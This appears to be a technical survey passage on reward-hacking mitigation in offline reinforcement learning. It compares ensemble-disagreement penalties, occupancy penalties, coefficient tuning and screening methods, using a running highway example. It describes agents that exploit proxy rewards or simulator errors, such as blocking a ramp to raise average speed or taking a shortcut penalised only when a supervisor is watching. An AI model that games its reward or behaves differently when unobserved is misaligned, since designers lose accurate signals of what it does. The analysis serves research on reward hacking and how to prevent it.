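The penalty made the most difference on the last two tasks. For these, Yu and colleagues took records of robots running straight ahead and replaced the reward with a new formula, so the agent had to go beyond the data to score well. The best recorded episode would have earned 1,809 under the jumping reward, less than half of what MOPO achieved. The four-legged robot learned to run at 45 degrees but failed at 60 and 90.

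The penalty let the agent go well beyond the records wherever the simulator seemed reliable. That is a success for someone who wants new behavior from old records and trusts the new formula, but it is less reassuring for a designer who wants to keep the agent in familiar situations.

### A hard stop at a threshold

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) trains four models and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the simulated agent moves to an extra state called HALT, where it stays permanently and earns a large negative reward at every step. In the highway example, a threshold of 1 m/s would halt the agent at the blocked ramp with no records, where the predictions differ by up to 11 m/s. The agent could continue in the other three situations, where the predictions differ by 0.2 m/s.

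Large rewards beyond the threshold can't attract the agent, because the simulation stops before it can accumulate them. There is no penalty below the threshold. Yu and colleagues prefer a gradual penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in this pessimistic simulator can't exceed its real return by much, provided the simulator is accurate wherever the agent may go. The simulator has to be very accurate for this bound to be tight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, if its next-state probabilities are off by 0.001 in total variation, the bound allows the simulator to overstate the average reward by about 0.2.

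The experiments went better than that bound suggests. Without the hard stop, training often worked at first but got worse after a few hundred updates, as the policy exploited the simulator's errors. With the hard stop, learning was steadier, and the simulated return never substantially exceeded the real one. MOReL had the best average score on 12 of 20 datasets.

### Disagreement among imitators

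Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning*, penalize disagreement among models that imitate the demonstrator's actions. Their method, DRIL, trains five imitators on resampled copies of the demonstrations. Each imitator assigns a probability to every action, and the penalty for an action is the variance of its probability across the five imitators.

Suppose four imitators give braking probabilities of 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 in a familiar merge. The demonstrators brake only half the time, but the variance is just 0.0002 because the four estimates of how often they brake are nearly equal. If the imitators give probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 in an unfamiliar state, the variance is 0.075.

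DRIL clips the variance to a penalty of −1 if it is below a level that 98% of the demonstration data stay under, and +1 otherwise. The raw variance is never negative, so an agent penalized by it may learn to end the episode early to avoid further penalties. On the video game Breakout, with three demonstrations, the clipped penalty led to a score of 287 and the raw variance to 71. Plain copying scored 3.

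DRIL has no task reward, though a designer could add its penalty to one. It also trains the policy to copy the demonstrations directly, and Brantley and colleagues explain why with a small example. An agent moves along a chain of states and earns reward only in the last one. In the state just before it, the demonstrator goes forward 90% of the time and back 10%. A policy that always goes back from there will cycle between two states and never earn reward. But the penalty stays low, because every action the policy takes appears in the demonstrations and the imitators agree on it.

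A penalty on occupancy would catch this policy. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the demonstrator spends about 2% of its discounted time in those two states and the cycling policy spends all of it there, so the density ratio is about 45. Disagreement indicates whether the reference data cover a state and action, but not whether the policy goes there much more often than the demonstrator does.

### What the models cannot disagree about

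A hand-written formula gives a definite reward in every state, so there is no reward model for an ensemble to disagree about. All the disagreement comes from uncertainty about what will happen next or what the demonstrator would do. The theory behind both MOPO and MOReL also takes the reward as known, as Li and colleagues point out.

MOPO's software learns to predict the reward from the records, but this doesn't help, because the model learns what the formula returns rather than what the designer wants. Four networks can agree that traffic will move at 28 m/s past a blocked ramp without containing any information about how long people on the ramp will wait.

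Like a count-based penalty, an ensemble-disagreement penalty can miss a familiar, well-predicted state even if the reward formula is wrong there. In the highway example with many records of blocked ramps, the blocked ramp has a higher penalized reward (27.8) than free flow (24.8).

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned simulator with the true dynamics and left everything else unchanged. Penalties based on uncertainty about the dynamics are then zero everywhere, and the methods that rely on them failed on most of the tasks. The cause was an error in value estimates, not a flawed reward. But the result implies that a designer with an accurate highway simulator gets no protection from a dynamics penalty, however strange the states the agent visits. Disagreement among imitators would remain, because it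 depends on what the demonstrations cover.

The two 2020 papers on learned simulators don't claim to solve this problem. Yu and colleagues warn that it can be hard to write a reward that produces the desired behavior, and Kidambi and colleagues call for scrutiny of how people design rewards.

### How well disagreement tracks real error

Disagreement may still be useful for its original purpose of detecting where a simulator is wrong. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well several penalties rank predictions by their true error. In one test, they trained models on one dataset and evaluated them on data from other policies controlling the same robot. In the other, they trained policies in the simulator with no penalty, chose the five whose returns the simulator overestimated most, and replayed their simulated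 steps in the real environment. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Penalty | Runner, other policies' data | Runner, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's largest standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL's largest distance | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

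The ensemble standard deviation combines the members' disagreement with the noise each member predicts. It did slightly better than the penalties in MOPO and MOReL. All three penalties became noticeably less accurate on the runner when policies exploited the simulator, but not on the hopper.

Even the exploitation test probably overstates how well the disagreement penalty works, because its policies were trained without a penalty and had no incentive to find states where the models were wrong but agreed. A policy trained with the penalty does have that incentive, for the same reason that optimizing against a density model tends to find the model's errors.

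Lu, Ball and colleagues also tested whether the penalties detect distance from the data. The ensemble standard deviation distinguished the worst tenth of prediction errors from the rest with a score of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.5. For the tenth of states and actions farthest from the data, the score was 0.79. Some points far from the data had low uncertainty. They suggest that this may be why these methods work well, since the agent can practice in new states that the simulator predicts correctly. But low uncertainty far from the data is a problem for a designer who wants to keep the agent near the data because the reward may fail elsewhere.

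These measurements are from 2021, but the basic approach has changed little. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still measures uncertainty by the largest standard deviation, as MOPO does, and concedes that the predicted uncertainty may not match the true dynamics outside the data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) says that prediction errors outside the data are typically highly correlated with the ensemble's uncertainty, but that poor uncertainty estimates often hurt performance.

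### When all the members are wrong together

The members of an ensemble usually have the same architecture and the same gaps in their data, so they can make the same mistake. If member $i$'s error is $b + e_i$, where $b$ is common to all members and $e_i$ is specific to member $i$, the spread of their predictions depends only on the $e_i$. Adding members gives a better estimate of how much they differ but doesn't help estimate $b$.

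The very short gaps in the highway example show how this can happen. Suppose the logs contain only moderate gaps, and traffic in them moves faster when cars accelerate. All four networks extend this pattern to gaps so short that, in reality, any braking would set off a traffic wave. The networks share an error of 20 m/s, but the spread of their predictions is 0.07. The penalized reward for these gaps is the highest in the table, so the policy settles on them, and training in the simulator never corrects it.

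Imitators can fail the same way. If every driver in the demonstrations follows the car ahead, all the imitators may predict that a driver would follow it onto the shoulder. DRIL's guarantee does not cover this case. It depends on a constant that compares the density ratio inside some set of states with the imitators' smallest variance outside it. If the policy can reach a state that the demonstrator never visits, and the imitators agree completely about some action there, then including that state in the set makes the density ratio infinite, and leaving it out makes the smallest variance zero. Either way the constant is infinite, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

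Neural networks can also agree about an unfamiliar state because they process it much like a familiar one. Lu, Ball and colleagues mention *feature collapse*, in which a network's internal representations of very different inputs end up close together.

### Making the members more varied

Using different starting weights and resampled data to make the members differ more helps to some extent, but resampling can't add a situation that no record contains. Adding members doesn't reliably help either. Lu, Ball and colleagues found that the best number of models depended on the robot, the data and the penalty, and that more models sometimes made the penalty track errors less well.

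Brantley and colleagues also tried replacing the five imitators with a single network, switching off random parts of it to get five different predictions. This version scored higher than the full ensemble on two of three games and lower on the third. It takes less computation, and its scores suggest that training the imitators separately added little useful independence.

Training the members to differ has had more success. EDAC trains an ensemble of value functions to respond differently to changes in the action. In Upadhyay's comparison of published scores, it averaged 92.9 on nine robot datasets, while SAC-N, a similar method that doesn't train its members to differ, averaged 83.5. As in the tests of CQL, the evaluation used the same reward as training.

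*SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by dropping disagreement. Like Wanjari, they use the distance to the nearest records, but they apply it to simulated steps and include the next state. They report that this tracked the simulator's errors better than ensemble penalties did and improved the scores of both MOPO and a modified MOReL. The distance doesn't shrink when several networks make the same mistake, so it suits a designer who cares about familiarity itself. But it would still be small for a blocked ramp that appears often in the logs.

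### Calibrating the spread

A spread of 0.5 may be alarming in one task and trivial in another. Upadhyay's method, UNIQ, puts the spread on a common scale using *conformal calibration*, which sets a threshold from errors on held-out data. The ensemble here consists of value functions, not simulators. For each held-out record, the method computes how far the value of a state is from the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then finds a level $\hat q$ that covers a chosen share of these errors, such as 90%, and divides the spread by it:

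$$u(s) = \frac{\text{spread}(s)}{\hat q}$$

If the spread is 0.5, then $u$ is 0.25 when $\hat q$ is 2, and $u$ is 5 when $\hat q$ is 0.1. Training is more cautious where $u$ is high.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 on the nine datasets, and IQL, the method it builds on, averaged 81.6. In a single-run test, removing the calibration lowered the score on varied hopper records from 59.3 to 16.1. The size of that effect is uncertain, because the main results give 101.6 for the same dataset, averaged over three runs that should include the one that scored 59.3.

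Calibration can't reveal an error that all the value functions share. They learn from the hand-written formula, so they can agree on a high value for a state the designer would hate. Upadhyay describes $\hat q$ as a global scale factor, not a guarantee for each state. Dividing every spread by the same number doesn't change their order, and a spread of zero stays zero. The coverage guarantee also applies only at the moment of calibration and only to data like the held-out records, while the penalty matters most in states unlike those records.

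### Shortening the simulated experience

Most methods that use learned simulators also limit the length of each *rollout*, a stretch of simulated experience that starts from a recorded state. MOPO's rollouts last at most five steps, which leaves little time for errors to build up or for the agent to move far from the data.

Sims and colleagues found that short rollouts cause a separate error. Some states are reachable only on the last step, so the agent never acts from them and nothing corrects their estimated values. Training then spreads any overestimates to earlier states. In their tests the simulated rewards stayed below 10, but rewards alone would have had to be around 100 million to explain the inflated values. They conclude that the usual penalties had mainly been compensating for this problem. Their alternative uses pessimistic value estimates instead, and it still worked with a perfect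 simulator.

Longer rollouts can work better if something controls the simulator's errors. Lu, Ball and colleagues used 20-step rollouts with the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty and scored 43% higher on average than MOPO. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) removed the penalty in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. Their method, NEUBAY, uses disagreement only to decide when to end a rollout and routinely simulates 64 to 512 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the estimated value at the end of a rollout has a weight of 95% after five steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512, so overestimating it matters much less in long rollouts. NEUBAY was competitive with the leading conservative methods across 33 datasets and set new records on seven.

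Ni and colleagues illustrate the drawback of a penalty with two slot machines. The data cover only one machine, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's spread is about ten times larger for the other machine, so a large enough penalty keeps the agent on the familiar one even if the other pays more. Their agent instead tries the unfamiliar machine briefly and then sticks with whichever pays better.

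This works well if the reward measures what the designer wants. But if the reward is average speed, the same kind of agent could try blocking the ramp and then leave it blocked.

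## Setting the penalty's strength and reading the combined objective

Every penalty discussed so far has a strength that the designer must choose, usually the coefficient $\lambda$. If she can't observe the true reward, she can't directly tell whether she has chosen well.

### The theorem's value and the values that worked

The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues gives $\lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The designer can measure $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ by running the reference policy and recording the hand-written reward. She can't measure $r$ that way, because it is the hand-written reward's correlation with the true reward. But the formula still limits $\lambda$ to at most $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$, and $\lambda$ changes slowly when $r$ is modest, falling from $0.95\,\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ at $r = 0.3$ to $0.80\,\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ at $r = 0.6$.

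Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven coefficients in each environment with their training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). It trains a discriminator to tell the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's, and the discriminator's output serves as an estimate of the logarithm of the density ratio. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs when the penalty applies to states and actions together. The second column gives the correlation at which the theorem would give that coefficient.

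| $\lambda / \sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ | Matching $r$ | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | −59.1 | −27.2 | −164.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 0.9998 | −58.2 | −11.2 | −127.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | −54.4 | −11.7 | −93.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.4 | −12.0 | −55.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.2 | −12.2 | −47.5 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −1.4 | −12.3 | −50.9 | 8.6 |
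| 1 | 0 | −1.9 | −12.2 | −113.3 | 8.0 |
| Reference policy | | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |

The best coefficient was 0.2 standard deviations in three environments and 0.02 in the fourth. The theorem gives values that low only for an almost perfect proxy. The theorem has to cover the least favorable true reward, and the true rewards in these environments were probably more favorable.

Laidlaw and colleagues picked these coefficients by comparing true rewards, which a designer can't do. Guessing too low is more dangerous than guessing too high. In traffic, a coefficient of 0.2 beat the reference and 0.05 led to a collapse. At 0.1 the median looked fine, but the standard deviation across the five runs was about 30,000, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

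Choosing a large coefficient isn't always safe either. In the glucose simulator, a coefficient of one standard deviation produced a policy that performed well below the reference. In theory this coefficient is strong enough for any positive $r$, so the more likely causes are poor optimization and errors in the estimated density ratio, which a large coefficient magnifies.

A coefficient that works in one implementation may not work in another. In the tomato grid, Laidlaw and colleagues report a true reward of 8.6 at $\lambda = 0.025$ and 8.0 at $\lambda = 0.05$. When Liu and colleagues ran ORPO with nine values of $\lambda$ between 0.021 and 0.05, the true reward was below 1 every time, for reasons that are unclear.

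### Searching over the correlation

Liu and colleagues tune $r$ and have no separate $\lambda$. Their Max-Min method trains a policy to maximize its exact worst-case return at a given $r$. They trained policies at nine values of $r$, from 0.1 to 0.9, and say they chose the value whose policy had the best worst-case return. A designer could apply this rule because it uses only the proxy reward and the density ratio. They settled on 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both the tomato grid and a chatbot.

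Their tables also give the true reward at every $r$, which makes it possible to check the choices. (The scale for traffic differs from the one above.)

| Environment | Chosen $r$ | True reward there | Best in the search | Worst in the search | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −750 | −733 | −1,428 | −1,004 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −11.0 | −11.0 | −19.3 | −12.0 |
| Glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −48.2 | −33.3 | −169.3 | −79.7 |
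| Tomato grid | 0.4 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 0.1 | 6.0 |

All four choices beat the reference, and three were at or near the best available. Of the 36 policies in the search, 23 did worse than the reference, so a designer who picked $r$ at random would probably have ended up with reward hacking.

However, the rule is less reliable than these results suggest. In the tomato grid, the policy trained at $r = 0.2$ had a better reported worst case (−0.72) than the one trained at 0.4 (−1.37). These figures exclude steps that the reference never takes. The policy trained at 0.2 took such steps about 0.2% of the time and the one trained at 0.4 about 0.001%, so 0.4 is the better choice only if the designer counts each of those steps as extremely bad.

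Comparing worst cases at different values of $r$ is also unfair, because a higher $r$ rules out more of the bad true rewards. Scoring every policy at the same $r$ would be fairer, but it can also mislead. At $r = 0.4$, the tomato policy trained at 0.1 has a better worst case (−1.12) than the chosen policy, but its true reward was 0.1, compared with 8.2 for the chosen policy.

The reference policy scores zero on this scale because Liu and colleagues normalize all rewards to average zero under it. The chosen policies scored −268 in traffic, −63 in the pandemic, −1.7 in glucose, −1.4 in the tomato grid and −0.1 for the chatbot. If the reference had been one of the candidates, the rule would have picked it every time. The chosen policies improved the true reward, but the worst-case bound didn't guarantee this.

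### Advice for an unknown correlation

Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate $r$, around 0.3 to 0.4, because those values performed best in traffic and the tomato grid, but the results in their other two environments don't support this. The pandemic policies scored about −19 at both values, and the glucose policies scored about −118,000 at $r = 0.3$ and −114,000 at $r = 0.4$, all far below the reference.

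They also suggest estimating $r$. The designer samples state-action pairs from the reference policy, finds the true reward for each, computes the correlation between the true and proxy rewards, and uses the lower end of a confidence interval. With 100 independent samples and an estimate of 0.6, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. The theorem's coefficient then lies between $0.70\,\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ and $0.89\,\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$, which is precise enough to be useful.

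Estimating the correlation $r$ from a sample works badly when $r$ depends on rare states. In the invented highway merge, a sample of 100 moments has a 37% chance of containing no blocked ramp. If it contains none, the estimated $r$ is 1 and the formula sets $\lambda$ to zero. A designer who samples should seek out the rarest recorded situations and weight them by how often they occur.

A third proposal, which Liu and colleagues haven't tested, avoids choosing a single $r$. For each possible $r$, they would compare a policy's worst-case return with the best achievable worst-case return at that $r$. They would then choose the policy whose largest shortfall across all $r$ is smallest.

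### When no coefficient works

All of this assumes that a good coefficient exists. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, tests whether one does. A usable $\lambda$ must give a desired policy, trained on the true reward, a higher penalized score than both the reference policy and a policy that hacks the proxy.

Let $J$ be a policy's proxy return and $D$ its divergence from the reference. The desired policy beats the reference if $J_{\text{desired}} - \lambda D_{\text{desired}} > J_{\text{ref}}$, which sets an upper limit on $\lambda$. It beats the hacking policy if $J_{\text{desired}} - \lambda D_{\text{desired}} > J_{\text{hack}} - \lambda D_{\text{hack}}$. When the hacking policy is farther from the reference than the desired policy is, this sets a lower limit:

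$$\frac{J_{\text{hack}} - J_{\text{desired}}}{D_{\text{hack}} - D_{\text{desired}}} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{J_{\text{desired}} - J_{\text{ref}}}{D_{\text{desired}}}$$

(The paper prints the lower limit as an upper one. With that sign, a small enough $\lambda$ would nearly always pass, so the many failures reported below suggest that the slip is only in the text.)

Suppose the reference has a proxy return of 10, the desired policy has 14 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy has 40. The upper limit on $\lambda$ is $4/2 = 2$. If the hacking policy's divergence is 10, the lower limit is $26/8 = 3.25$, so no $\lambda$ gives the desired policy the highest score. The highest-scoring policy changes from the hacking policy to the reference at $\lambda = 3$. If the hacking policy's divergence is 30, the lower limit is $26/28 \approx 0.93$, and any $\lambda$ between 0.93 and 2 works.

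Whether the condition holds depends on how much proxy reward each policy gains per unit of divergence. The desired policy gains 2 per unit. The hacking policy gains 3 per unit at a divergence of 10, but only 1 per unit at a divergence of 30. So the penalty fails at any strength when a hack gains a very large proxy reward for a small divergence.

Replacing the penalty with a hard limit on divergence doesn't solve the problem. An agent that follows the hacking policy in 20% of episodes and the reference in the rest has a proxy return of 16. If $D$ is the root chi-squared divergence, the agent's divergence is 20% of the hacking policy's, or 2 in the case where no $\lambda$ works. In that case, the agent is the same distance from the reference as the desired policy but earns more proxy reward.

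The coefficient $\lambda$ is easy to set in the invented highway merge. With the smooth policy as the desired one and a root chi-squared penalty, any $\lambda$ between 0.29 and 2.86 works. The theorem's value, 2.66, is near the top of this range. A designer who used the theorem with a badly wrong $r$, anywhere from 0.14 to 0.99, would still get a usable coefficient.

### Four gridworlds

Opryshko and colleagues applied the test to four small gridworlds. In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upward, but a cell that gives a false bonus leads it to push the box down. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, though the designer never wants the agent to use it. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes the reward for worthless rocks higher than the reward for diamonds.

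For each world, the reference was a policy trained in a version without the hack. All three policies were made partly random, either by favoring actions with higher estimated values (softmax) or by taking a random action 5% of the time. The divergences were estimated from 1,000 episodes. The table gives the share of 10 training runs in which some positive $\lambda$ passed.

| Randomness and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
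|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, root chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, root chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

These figures count a run as a success even if its $\lambda$ would fail in the other runs, so a designer who had to fix one value in advance might do worse. The results also depend heavily on the method used to make the policies random, which has little to do with reward hacking. Changing that method raises the success rate in Box Moving from 0% to 60% and lowers it in Absent Supervisor from 100% to 40%.

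More importantly, the test ranks three fixed policies and does not train any policy with the penalty. Training might find a policy that improves on the reference without matching the desired one, and the test would not count that as a success. Training with ORPO did improve on the reference in a different tomato gridworld, from 5.9 to 9.2. That reference was a well-trained policy with 10% random actions, so it probably visited most of the states that a better policy would visit. The references in the table, by contrast, came from worlds with the hack removed.

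Passing the test doesn't guarantee a good result either. In the example where $\lambda$ can lie between 0.93 and 2, the desired policy scores 11 at $\lambda = 1.5$. If the desired and hacking policies depart from the reference in unrelated ways, an agent that hacks in 5% of episodes and otherwise behaves as desired scores about 11.7, so training would favor occasional hacking.

A designer can run half of this test by training on the proxy with no penalty. This will usually produce a hacking policy, and she can measure its return and divergence. The other half requires the desired policy, which she doesn't have, so she needs a stand-in, such as a few recordings of someone doing the task better than the reference policy does.

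### Screening experience without a coefficient

Opryshko and colleagues propose Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), an alternative with no $\lambda$. The agent starts with data free of reward hacking and learns to predict rewards and long-run values from it. When a new step's reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the agent trains two copies of itself, one with the step in its data and one without. It scores both copies with its current predictions and keeps the step only if learning from it doesn't lower the score.

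MCVL performed about as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and in three simulated robot tasks with added false bonuses. It made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. In Tomato Watering, the researchers also had to supply a simulator that the bucket didn't affect.

Much of the benefit may come from the initial data. In another test, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward predictor after this first stage and trained on its predictions without the screening. This simpler method matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, though it failed badly in Absent Supervisor.

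MCVL suits cases where the reward suddenly rises because of something new, like a broken sensor. It would probably not catch the blocked on-ramp. Average speed is easy to compute from the cars' positions and speeds, so an accurate predictor would forecast high reward when the ramp is blocked. The reward would then match the prediction, and the agent would skip the check. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that, more generally, MCVL doesn't prevent bad behavior that the agent's predictions already favor.

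### What the agent is maximizing

A short hand-written reward has the advantage that anyone can read it, but adding a learned penalty takes this away. In ORPO, the reward that the agent receives at each step is

$$R'(s,a) = R_{\text{proxy}}(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\,\big(L(s,a) - 1\big)$$

where $L$ is the density ratio. The formula for $R_{\text{proxy}}$ may fit on one line. In all the environments except the chatbot, however, $L$ comes from a neural network with two layers of 256 units, which ORPO retrains in every round.

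Even with an exact $L$, the combined reward is hard to interpret because it depends on the agent's current behavior. The table shows the combined reward for the invented highway merge, using the theorem's $\lambda$.

| State | Average speed (m/s) | Combined reward under the smooth policy | Combined reward under the blocking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free flow | 25 | 24.2 | 25.3 |
| Slow merging | 15 | 23.5 | 15.3 |
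| Blocked ramp | 28 | 28.0 | 1.5 |

While the agent drives smoothly, a blocked ramp is still the most rewarding state. The reward for that state falls only as the agent blocks the ramp more often than the reference does. A designer inspecting the combined reward partway through training could therefore conclude that the penalty wasn't working, even though it would stop the agent from blocking the ramp for long.

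### Worst-case weights on named features

Liu and colleagues recover some readability with a variant called Linear Max-Min. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of named features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap to the car ahead. The weights are unknown but can't be negative, and the resulting reward must have correlation $r$ with the proxy. The method finds the weights that give the current policy the lowest return, trains the policy on the reward they define, and repeats.

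Suppose the proxy is speed alone, the correlation $r$ is 0.6, and speed, gap and smoothness are uncorrelated under the reference. A new policy raises speed by one standard deviation, but shrinks gaps by two and reduces smoothness by half a standard deviation. The correlation fixes the weight on speed at 0.6. The worst-case reward puts weights of 0.78 on gap and 0.19 on smoothness, for a return of about −1.05. The designer learns that the policy's greatest risk is in shrinking gaps, if she cares about them, and she can add a gap term to her formula.

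In traffic, the final weights for the policy trained with Linear Max-Min were 0.64 on speed, 0.07 on acceleration and 0.76 on gap. For the ordinary Max-Min policy, nearly all the weight was on gap. Liu and colleagues conclude that gap is the feature most open to exploitation. But in their plot of the weights during Linear Max-Min training, acceleration dominates and the weight on gap settles near zero. They don't reconcile the two results.

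The difficulty may arise partly because the method first transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated. Each transformed feature generally mixes several of the named ones, and the algorithm as printed has no step for converting the weights back. A weight labeled "gap" may therefore partly apply to speed.

In the pandemic simulator, the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns. Liu and colleagues first used only the proxy's own features, and the worst-case weights for every policy fell mostly on the term for the level of lockdown. When they added political cost, its weight was 0.95 for the ORPO policy, 0.97 for the Linear Max-Min policy, and zero for the ordinary Max-Min policy, which incurred no political cost. This diagnosis is useful, but it was possible only because they already knew which feature was missing.

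The worst-case returns show the same limitation. With only the proxy's features, Linear Max-Min had a worst case above the reference in both environments, by 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. A positive worst case guarantees improvement if the assumptions hold. With the true reward's features, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee covers wrong weights only on features the designer listed, and a short hand-written reward often omits a feature that matters because she never considered it.

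Some tasks also have no natural list of features. Liu and colleagues didn't use the method for glucose control because choosing among the simulator's many health measures requires medical knowledge.

### Logging the two terms separately

An easier aid, which is this author's suggestion and not from the papers above, is to log the hand-written reward and the penalty separately throughout training. The combined score can hold steady while that reward and the penalty both climb, which means the agent is gaining reward by moving into less familiar states. Replaying the moments with the largest density ratios would then show the designer where the agent is going, and she can judge a video of a blocked on-ramp even if she can't interpret the network that flagged it.

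The two logs also help with the unknown correlation. Instead of choosing $r$ beforehand, the designer can calculate how high $r$ would have to be for the bound to guarantee improvement. If $g$ is the gain in proxy return in standard deviations, the condition from the theorem rearranges to

$$r > \sqrt{1 - \frac{g^2}{\chi^2}}$$

In the highway merge, the smooth policy needs a correlation above 0.13, while the blocking policy needs one above 0.99, which few designers would expect from average speed.

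This calculation relies on the estimated density ratio, so an error in that estimate can make a bad policy look safe. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, Liu and colleagues found the discriminator's outputs stayed small for every policy, and they suspect it may have missed rare states outside the reference's support. The designer should therefore also watch some randomly chosen episodes, including ones where the logged penalty is low.
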